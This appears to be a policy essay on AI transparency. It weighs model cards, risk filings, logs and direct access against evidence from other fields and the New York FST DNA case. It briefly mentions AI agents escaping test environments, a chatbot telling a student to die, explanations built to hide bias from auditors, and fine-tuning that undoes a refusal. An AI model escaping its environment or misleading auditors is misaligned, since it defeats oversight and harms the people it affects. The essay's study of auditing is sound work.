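A model card is a short document that describes an AI model's training, uses, test results and limitations. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card in October 2022, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation.

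The researchers then tested whether cards affect what users do, which makes this one of the few experiments on the second question. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

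| | Models given a card | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second batch, a week later | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads in the first batch's control group rose by 2.4%, so the cards had no visible effect in that batch. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect, but this explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the control models too. The small number of models more likely explains the difference between the batches.

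Downloads are also an odd measure of success for a document meant to warn people. A card that describes a model as unsuitable for medical use should deter some hospitals, so a fall in downloads might be a good result. Later research examined the cards' contents rather than their effect. In 2025, Rao and colleagues compared the risks described in model cards with recorded AI incidents and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. A company can therefore fill in every section of a card and still omit a common way people misuse its model.

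### Risk statements in company filings

American public companies must describe their most significant risks in a yearly filing, the 10-K, and can face lawsuits if they mislead investors. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The Conference Board's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* reports that the share among the large companies in the S&P 500 index rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% by December 2025. Fewer than 3% of those companies' directors had AI expertise.

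The number of mentions is a poor measure of their quality. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies and found a lot of vague, standard wording. Large technology companies often attributed dangers to other people's misuse and rarely to their own systems. No company in the sample mentioned AI's environmental harm or the jobs it might displace.

More disclosure can make each statement less informative. Research on cybersecurity found that companies that warned of an attack were more likely to suffer one later, so investors could learn something from the warnings. The link weakened after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include the warning regardless of their exposure. Now that 83% of large companies name AI as a risk, an investor learns little when another company does the same.

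In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared the risks companies disclosed in SEC filings with AI incidents involving those companies. Of the 9,001 incidents they collected from three public databases, 1,901 involved companies with filings from both before and after the event. Language models did most of the sorting and agreed closely with a human on samples. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

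Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's owner, illustrate the difference. Alphabet had already warned investors about the kind of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But its filings listed no matching risk either before or after changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. This omission is not necessarily a breach, since the sites' loss of readers may cost Alphabet's investors nothing.

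The share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues cannot tell which event caused this, because ChatGPT's release, the EU's platform law, an American executive order and the AI Act all came within two years. The improvement was in what companies wrote, and the number of incidents did not fall. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves, and only about 1% led to a revision that specifically mentioned the incident.

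Some companies did fix their systems. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. But Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press. Their data cannot rule out that filings help indirectly, for instance by leading companies to monitor a risk internally. The data also exclude companies that were still private, such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

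### Evidence from the public sector

In *State of the Evidence*, Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023) reviewed research on algorithmic transparency for the Open Government Partnership, an international organisation that promotes openness in government. They kept 25 documents from more than 10,000 search results in academic databases, and other searches brought the total to 41. Only three concerned Latin America. The review mapped the literature without grading the quality of each work, so the number of documents is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

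Several works answer the first question by asking governments for information and counting the replies. Of 73 American freedom-of-information requests that mentioned an algorithm or source code, 21 produced the algorithm or code. Researchers in Brazil asked 30 municipalities about facial recognition on public transport. Twenty replied, 14 of those used the technology, and only six of the 14 answered the whole questionnaire.

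Other studies test how people react to invented cases. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a scholar of public administration, had participants read about a refused visa or a suspected welfare fraud and then asked how much they trusted the decision. An explanation raised trust more than a statement that experts could inspect the algorithm. Such experiments help answer the second question because they show how readers respond, but they can't answer the third. Higher trust is also not always desirable, since a convincing explanation of a wrong refusal may persuade a family not to appeal.

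### Where disclosure seems to have worked

Research on drinking water comes closer to measuring harm. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report for customers listing violations of water standards. Resources' *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* explains that suppliers serving 10,000 or more people must mail the report to households, while smaller ones may post a copy in a public place. Researchers could therefore compare suppliers that mailed the report with suppliers that only posted it.

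Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, measured the effect of disclosure on 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers that had to mail a water-quality report to customers cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) then matched similar suppliers in national data from 1990 to 2001 and again found a significant fall in violations of health standards, which lasted at least four years. They found no sign that suppliers had neglected less noticeable standards to achieve it.

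Households usually can't change their water supplier, just as an applicant can't choose another housing office. Disclosure can apparently work without competition, perhaps because managers dislike sending bad news to thousands of voters. But the water report compares the water with a regulator's numerical limit. New York City's hiring law and California's law on frontier models set no such limit, so readers of disclosures under those laws must decide for themselves what counts as bad.

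Violation counts also don't measure illness directly, and they depend on samples that the suppliers take themselves. In 2009, Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found evidence that some Massachusetts water suppliers took extra samples to avoid violations. Under the rule for bacteria, a large supplier broke the standard if more than 5% of a month's samples were positive. A supplier with three positive samples out of 40 would be at 7.5%, but 20 more clean samples would lower the figure to 5% and remove the violation without any change in the water. An AI supplier could lower its reported failure rate in the same way by adding easy test cases.

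Mining offers evidence on whether it matters where a company publishes its safety record. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires public companies that own American mines to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published those records elsewhere. Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, and that productivity also declined. Another summary of the research puts both safety improvements at about 11%.

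The citations matter most here because government inspectors issue them, whereas mine operators report their own injuries. Since the facts were already public, the improvement probably came from putting them in front of investors. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues found that share prices responded to the information. An AI law might have a similar effect if it required companies to include incident counts in their financial reports. The mining rule specifies which figures companies must report, so they can't leave any out by deciding that investors would not care.

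### Where better data changed the answer

For many years, the favourite example of successful disclosure was the letter grade for hygiene in restaurant windows. Los Angeles County introduced these grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, that customers had begun to respond to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%. The answer to all three questions seemed to be yes.

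Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the illness result in 2019 with more hospital data and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. The reanalysis removes the best evidence that grades prevented illness, though it does not prove that grades are useless. A country that introduced AI logs just after a scandal over wrongful refusals could easily make the same mistake, crediting the logs for a fall in refusals that might have happened anyway.

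Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. A surgeon could improve the figure by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues studied elderly heart attack patients across the United States, including those who had no surgery, so that patients whom surgeons turned away still counted. Patients and hospitals became better matched, but surgeons also avoided difficult cases. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients, at least in the short run.

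The housing supplier could improve its published error rate in the same way. Suppose its system wrongly refuses 6% of the 2,000 applicants with irregular incomes and 0.5% of the other 18,000. That makes 210 wrongful refusals among 20,000 applicants, or 1.05%. If the office sends everyone with an irregular income to a clerk instead, the system's rate falls to 0.5%. But if the clerks also wrongly refuse 6% of them, the office still wrongly refuses 210 people. Anyone measuring the effect of disclosure has to count wrongful refusals among all applicants, including those the system no longer handles.

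### Whether being recorded changes conduct

Body-worn police cameras have had more randomised trials than any of the measures above. In Rialto, California, in 2012 and 2013, officers wore cameras on randomly chosen shifts, and used force about half as often on those shifts as on the others. A much larger trial in Washington, D.C., randomly assigned cameras to roughly half of more than 2,000 officers. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock reported in 2019 that the cameras had no detectable effect on recorded uses of force or on complaints.

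Several things could explain the difference. Officers without cameras in Washington often worked alongside colleagues who had them, which would shrink any effect. Police also write the reports on their own use of force, so cameras might make them both use less force and report it more honestly, and the two changes would cancel out, as in the incident example. How officers use the cameras may also matter. In a comparison of ten trials by Barak Ariel and colleagues, force fell where officers followed the rule about keeping the camera on and rose where they chose when to record. Nobody assigned officers to follow the rule or break it, so this is weaker evidence than the trials themselves.

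A log of an AI system differs from a camera because software doesn't behave better when it is recorded. Logging could change only the behavior of people, such as the clerk who confirms a refusal in nine seconds or the supplier who decides whether to fix a known fault. The Washington result is a reason not to assume that it will. A government that requires logs may still get better evidence after a mistake, and it should judge the logs mainly by whether people harmed by the system get a correction sooner.

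### A trial that could measure the effect

A country where, say, 60 housing offices use AI systems could test one form of risk disclosure directly. Every year for four years, the national audit office would pick 200 refusals at random from each office and have caseworkers decide the applications again. It would mix in some approvals so that the caseworkers couldn't assume the answer was no, and compare each office's list of decisions with the front desk's list of applications so that nobody could leave cases out. Each office would learn its own error rate, and would have to start mailing it to applicants and the local council on a date chosen by lot.

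| Year | First 20 offices | Second 20 offices | Third 20 offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private | Private | Private |
| 2 | Published | Private | Private |
| 3 | Published | Published | Private |
| 4 | Published | Published | Published |

The first year provides the missing baseline. Careful offices can't choose to publish early, and a change in benefit law would affect all three groups at once. Because every office knows its own rate from the start, the differences in years 2 and 3 would show the effect of publishing the rate beyond that of knowing it.

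Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong at first and publication reduces this to 3.75%. If the offices were otherwise alike, the researchers would need about 4,200 refusals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Mistakes tend to cluster within an office, which might double the number needed. Years 2 and 3 together supply 12,000 refusals in each group, so the trial would probably be large enough. At half an hour per case, rechecking 12,000 refusals a year would take about four people, plus some extra time for the approvals.

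The audit office should also track waiting times, wrongful approvals and the cases that clerks decide without the system, in case offices improve one figure by letting another get worse. It could survey applicants and councillors to find out whether they read the notice. If errors fell although hardly anyone had read it, the managers' fear of embarrassment may have been enough to reduce them.

Some people will object that the last offices keep their error rates from applicants for three years. The audit office could partly answer this by making every office pay any family that the recheck finds it wrongly refused. Governments often phase in rules anyway, as the EU is doing for high-risk systems. Operators there can influence their own deadline by choosing when to buy or change a system, but they couldn't if a draw set the deadlines.

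Shared suppliers are a harder problem. If 30 of the offices rent the same system and bad publicity in one town makes the supplier fix the system, the other 29 offices improve too, and the measured effect of publication will be too small. Putting all of a supplier's offices in the same group would avoid this, but a country may have only five suppliers, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

A similar trial could test logging by varying when appeals officers get access to full log entries, then counting how many wrongful refusals they correct and how quickly. Nobody could run such a trial for catastrophic risks, because there are so few frontier developers and no past catastrophes to count. Researchers would instead have to count more frequent warning signs, such as AI agents escaping their test environments, and get those counts from a source other than the developers.

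## What direct access reveals that these measures do not

Even if a trial showed that logs or risk statements reduce harm, outsiders might still be able to find some faults only by opening the system. In the best-documented example, the DNA program at New York City's crime laboratory discarded part of the evidence for six years without its users knowing.

### The DNA program that dropped data

The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner began using its Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in April 2011. The program compared a mixed DNA sample with a suspect's DNA at 15 places on the genome, called loci. At each locus it calculated a likelihood ratio:

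LR = P(evidence if the suspect contributed) / P(evidence if an unknown person did instead)

It then multiplied the 15 ratios together. A result above 1 supports the prosecution and a result below 1 supports the defence.

*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory then took FST offline almost immediately for maintenance and brought it back in June with a new function. The function removed a locus from the calculation if the DNA variants found there were so common that their frequencies added up to 97% or more in any of four population groups. Removing a locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. The laboratory did not report the change to the state commission that had approved FST, and went on to use the program in about 1,350 criminal investigations.

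Defence lawyers spent years asking for the code. Richard Torres, a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, recounts that a colleague and some student interns built their own program from the laboratory's published calculations. Its results on the laboratory's test samples often matched FST's, but when they differed, the group could not tell which program was wrong. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence team in one case. According to Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, the team's experts re-ran the test samples and got an unexpected figure for DNA from a pen. They traced it to the function, which had dropped three loci with ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. The product of these ratios is 2.2, so dropping them more than halved the evidence against the suspect in this sample, although the first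 locus alone favoured the defence.

Two groups noticed wrong numbers first and then found the cause in the code, so reading the code was not the only way to detect the fault. But the laboratory had refused to release even a working copy of FST, so the experts needed a court order both to run the program and to read its code.

Matthews and colleagues later measured the effect by running FST with and without the function. The function dropped data in 104 of the laboratory's 439 test mixtures. They also made 28,000 comparisons with people whose DNA was not in the sample. In five of these, the function turned a result that did not implicate the person into one that did. About as many results changed in the other direction, and both versions produced 23 false matches in total. With the function, however, the number of false matches that the laboratory would have described as at least "moderate"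 support for the prosecution rose from five to nine. The researchers found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants.

### Whether the three measures would have found it

By the time the laboratory published its method in a journal in 2012, its programmers had added the function, but Buckleton and colleagues note that neither the article nor the validation materials mentioned it. A duty to disclose important changes might not have helped, because someone who sincerely believes that a change is trivial will leave it out of a risk statement. In 2017 the laboratory's assistant director swore that the change had not affected the program's methodology and so did not have to go to the commission.

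The laboratory did not need self-assessment to discover the function, because its own programmers had written it and described it in a comment in the code. They also tested it in 2011 by comparing results before and after the change on twelve samples (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019, *Quantifying the impact of post-validation modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool*). If the laboratory had picked twelve at random from mixtures like its 439, the chance of including at least one affected sample would have been 1 − (335/439)^12, or 96%. So the laboratory was well placed to see that results could change, but it had no one else to decide whether that mattered.

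A log could have exposed the function if it had recorded the ratio at every locus, because the dropped loci would have been missing. A log with only the sample, the program version and the final figure would have revealed much less. An expert could have compared the April and June versions by running both on the same sample, but that would again have required a working copy. Programmers who thought the function too minor to report would probably not have logged it either.

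### The argument that substitutes entrench secrecy

Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada argued in 2023 that this kind of dependence was built into the draft EU AI Act.

1. People who see a system's code or data can check it for themselves, while people who receive an explanation depend on whoever wrote it.
2. The provider writes the explanation and decides what goes into it.
3. Nobody outside reliably checks it. Most providers certify their own systems, and regulators hear about faults mainly from providers.
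4. Once lawmakers accept explanation as a form of transparency, opening the system seems unnecessary, so secrecy becomes normal.

They conclude that explanation cannot replace disclosure, especially when public bodies make decisions about people's lives. Public bodies should require suppliers to give up secrecy as a condition of sale and should prefer models simple enough to understand.

The second premise has good technical support. Software that explains a complex model usually builds a simpler model that imitates it. Two such imitations can produce different explanations for the same refusal, and a supplier can choose the more flattering explanation. Researchers have built explanations that hide a model's bias from auditors. The premise applies well to risk reports and self-assessments and less well to logs, because the supplier chooses which fields to log but cannot easily choose what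 each day's entries will contain.

The third premise is weaker now than when it was written. The final Act lets anyone complain to a regulator about a suspected breach, and it requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A household refused housing benefit could therefore complain, although it still could not inspect anything.

The fourth is a prediction about how institutions behave, and there is little evidence for it. Dutch government auditors found that ministries knew little about the algorithms they had outsourced and referred questions to the supplier. This shows that secrecy is common, but not that explanations caused it. Anthropic's published risk report had the opposite effect in one respect, because METR's review of it let outsiders see internal data they would not otherwise have seen.

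The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay raises a related worry that a right to an explanation helps individuals while the public loses its say over what the government buys. American freedom-of-information law mostly doesn't cover records held by contractors. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of requests for records, but requesters couldn't get those held by its main shuttle contractor. The indirect measures have an advantage here because they can bind private suppliers directly.

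### Why the code may not be enough either

Defenders of the indirect measures can reply that code reveals little about a system's effects, whereas logs show what it did to real people. Buckleton and colleagues provide the best evidence for the claim about code. They looked at 18 faults in released DNA programs, all of which people had found by testing or using the program or by repeating its calculations, and none by code review alone. One fault, in EuroForMix, whose code is public, changed the result by a factor of more than 1,000 for nine of 52 people who had contributed to a sample. Buckleton and colleagues could not see the mistake in the code even after its author had shown them where to look.

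These researchers develop STRmix, the program that replaced FST, so they have an interest in the question. They chose faults they had been involved with, and few outsiders have had long, unrestricted access to this sort of code, so it isn't surprising that outsiders found little by reading it. The researchers also accept that a code review could have found the FST function.

Two of their examples from other fields support logging more directly. Ireland's national system for medical images lost the "<" sign when it passed reports to other software, so a report of "<50%" narrowing in an artery arrived as "50%". A radiologist noticed in 2017, and a review found no harm to patients. The housing system's misread rent is the same type of fault. A log that keeps the text before and after each transfer would expose such faults even if each program looked correct on its own.

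The other example is the ozone hole. In the 1980s, software for an American satellite left out readings that were far from what scientists expected. After a British team measured a large loss of ozone from the ground in 1985, researchers were able to find the same loss in the satellite's data because the raw readings still existed. Buckleton and colleagues argue that no code review would have helped, since the software worked as intended. This seems to overlook that a reader of the code would have seen that it discarded extreme values and could have asked why, which is much the same question that FST's function raised.

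The reply succeeds against the claim that publishing code is enough. It doesn't show that a supplier's own account can replace access, because the people who found these faults worked from the software or its real output. Buckleton and colleagues themselves think defendants should be able to have the code reviewed under supervision. STRmix's makers also lend defence experts a working copy for 60 days at a time, which may be more useful than code review.

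### When secrecy should give way

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat public bodies, and some private companies, as agents of the public. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but can serve its own interests because the principal can't watch. An operator that warns that opening its system would allow gaming or reveal trade secrets may be telling the truth, or may be hiding a badly designed system, so courts and regulators should not take its word for it when deciding whether the system may stay closed.

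The proposed test begins with an "error profile", which covers how often the system is wrong, in which direction, and for which groups. Publishing this does not reveal the method or how to cheat it. If errors fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly go one way, the law should presume that the operator must disclose more, unless the operator can justify the pattern.

The housing system wrongly refuses 6% of applicants with irregular incomes, twelve times its rate for everyone else. Suppose it wrongly approves only 30 applicants a year, compared with the 210 it wrongly refuses. Each wrongful refusal saves the office money, so this seven-to-one ratio is a reason for suspicion. The office might answer that irregular incomes are hard to assess. That is a fair defence if its clerks also get 6% of these cases wrong, but if they get only 2% wrong, the office would need a further explanation.

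The required disclosure would then depend on the audience, since applicants, the public and competitors use information differently. Cofone and Strandburg think that operators can usually reveal the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices even when the secret is genuine. In this case, applicants might learn which facts count against them and how the office set its threshold, while only a regulator would see the old applications the system learned from.

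This rule is more practical than full openness or full secrecy, but it would probably have missed FST. The number of false matches was the same with and without the hidden function, so the error profile would have raised little suspicion. The test also needs someone trustworthy to measure the errors. Amazon tested a hiring tool it was developing and found that it disadvantaged women, but the public learned of this from a Reuters report in 2018. The law would therefore have to require the measurement and let an outsider repeat it.

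### Whether one kind of access can replace another

Cen and colleagues offer a way to avoid many of these disputes. They list seven things that AI companies have and their opponents usually lack: the model, the data, internal documents, logs, expertise, computing power and the software tools to run tests. Having more of one can, in many cases, make up for having less of another. Someone who can't see the source code may learn as much from design documents, internal test results and supervised use of the system.

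In one example, a publisher accuses a developer of training a language model on its articles, and the developer replies that the model only predicts likely journalistic phrases. The publisher could test this by requesting an article from models released before and after its publication. If only the later models can reproduce it, prediction is a poor explanation. If the developer has retired the old models, it could let the publisher search the training data instead. A company determined to protect a secret could also accept an adverse inference, meaning the court may assume that the withheld evidence was unfavourable to it.

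A substitute is acceptable on their account only if it works equally well for proving the claimant's point and gives the claimant at least as much benefit for the risk the company takes. The New York Times's lawsuit shows how easily a substitute can fall short. OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. After the Times had spent more than 150 hours on the search, the programs and search results on one machine were lost, and each side blamed the other. Access to data is much less useful if the company also controls the only tools for searching it.

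Exchangeability also depends on knowing what question the substitute must answer. The Legal Aid Society's home-made program used published formulas, test data and student labour in place of FST's code. It showed that something was wrong but not what, and it did not persuade state judges to order disclosure. Nobody can say which substitute would reveal a fault without knowing what fault to look for. Exchangeability therefore suits a lawsuit about a specific claim better than a general inspection.

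Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Black-box testing can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. With access to the weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input make failure more likely, and use them to guide the search. The auditor can also train the model further. A model that has learned to refuse to explain how to make a poison may still be capable of explaining it, and a little extra training can make it do so.

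Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests to help them decide where to look. They suggest that companies could provide much of this through a remote connection or in a secure room, without handing over a copy of the weights. The case for access to weights is strongest when the auditor can change the model. Karvonen and colleagues' test of internal access, which had discouraging results, did not allow such changes.

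### Full access in confidence

A secure room is one version of what Frank Pasquale called qualified transparency, in which a regulator or court expert sees everything but has a legal duty to keep it secret. Söderlund argues in *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) that the AI Act adopts this model, although the Act never uses the term.

In the Act as adopted in 2024, national market surveillance authorities have the widest powers. They can read all the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system, examine the data used to train and test it, and inspect premises without notice. They can demand the source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other tests have not settled the question. A supplier cannot refuse by claiming trade secrecy, because EU trade secrets law allows disclosure to authorities that need the information for their work.

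Notified bodies, the private organisations that certify products such as medical devices before sale, get less access. The Commission originally proposed letting them see source code, but the final text gives them access to the model's relevant parameters instead. Söderlund suspects that suppliers doubted whether these bodies could keep secrets. For a system that learned its rules from data, the parameters may be more informative than the source code.

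Most Annex III systems, including the housing office's, never go to a notified body, so the first outsider to look inside would normally be an authority investigating after something had gone wrong. That authority may not have the staff to do it. Söderlund points to the underfunding of data protection authorities, and to a survey in which more than 60% of EU companies that tried to hire technology specialists had difficulty finding them. Some countries may also choose to enforce the rules weakly. Authorities will make serious use of these powers only after the high-risk duties begin to apply.

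Confidential access also requires the public to trust the inspector. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Google favoured its own services in search results. It closed the case with a short statement that some changes could plausibly have improved the results. Pasquale suspected that political appointees had overruled the staff, but outsiders could not examine the evidence. The European Commission investigated similar allegations and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

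The FST review had the same weakness. Torres writes that the judge's order stopped the expert from describing the code's problems to anyone outside the case, so lawyers for other defendants knew that something was wrong but not what. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the judge lifted the order in October 2017 at a news organisation's request. An inspector can describe a fault publicly without revealing the code, so a law that grants confidential access should require the inspector to tell the people affected what is wrong, in enough detail for them to challenge their own results.

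### Which faults each measure can find

Indirect measures can replace direct access better for some faults than for others. Road tests, for example, exposed Volkswagen's false claim about its diesel cars' emissions. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and switched on the pollution controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. Researchers later found the responsible code on the cars' computers, which showed that the cheating was deliberate.

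Code review and ordinary testing can both miss rare faults. In 2014 a laboratory in Queensland noticed that STRmix gave two slightly different figures for the same person. The cause was a fault that appeared only in unusual mixtures, and the laboratory had to issue new statements in 23 cases. Buckleton and colleagues doubt that code review would have found the fault, and think ordinary testing would probably have missed it too.

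In the table, direct access means a qualified outsider has the code, weights, training data and a working copy, but not the records of daily use.

| Fault | Risk disclosure | Self-assessment | Logs | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden design choice | Unlikely: the maker may think it too minor to mention, as with FST | Partly: the maker knows about the choice but may wrongly judge it harmless | Partly: only if the log records the intermediate steps | Likely: an expert can trace an odd result to the rule behind it |
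| Biased outcomes | Partly: only if the law requires error rates for each group | Likely if the operator tests each group, as Amazon did, but it may keep the result secret | Likely if someone adds the right answers and the applicants' groups | Likely with a working copy and good test cases; code alone seldom shows bias |
| Rare failure | Unlikely: nobody can publish a fault that they have not found | Partly: tests miss combinations that nobody thought to try | Partly: the log preserves the case, but someone must notice it | Partly: weights allow a better search, but experts can overlook a fault even in the right lines of code |
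| Misuse by staff | Unlikely: the statement describes the system and its intended use | Partly: managers can check on staff but may share the blame | Likely if the log shows who did what and when, unless staff work around the system | Unlikely: the code and weights are the same whoever uses them |
| False safety claim | Unlikely alone: the false claim is itself the disclosure, though critics can then test it | Unlikely: whoever makes the claim also judges it | Partly: results in use can contradict the claim if the supplier cannot alter them | Likely: an outsider can repeat the tests and may find out whether the maker cheated |
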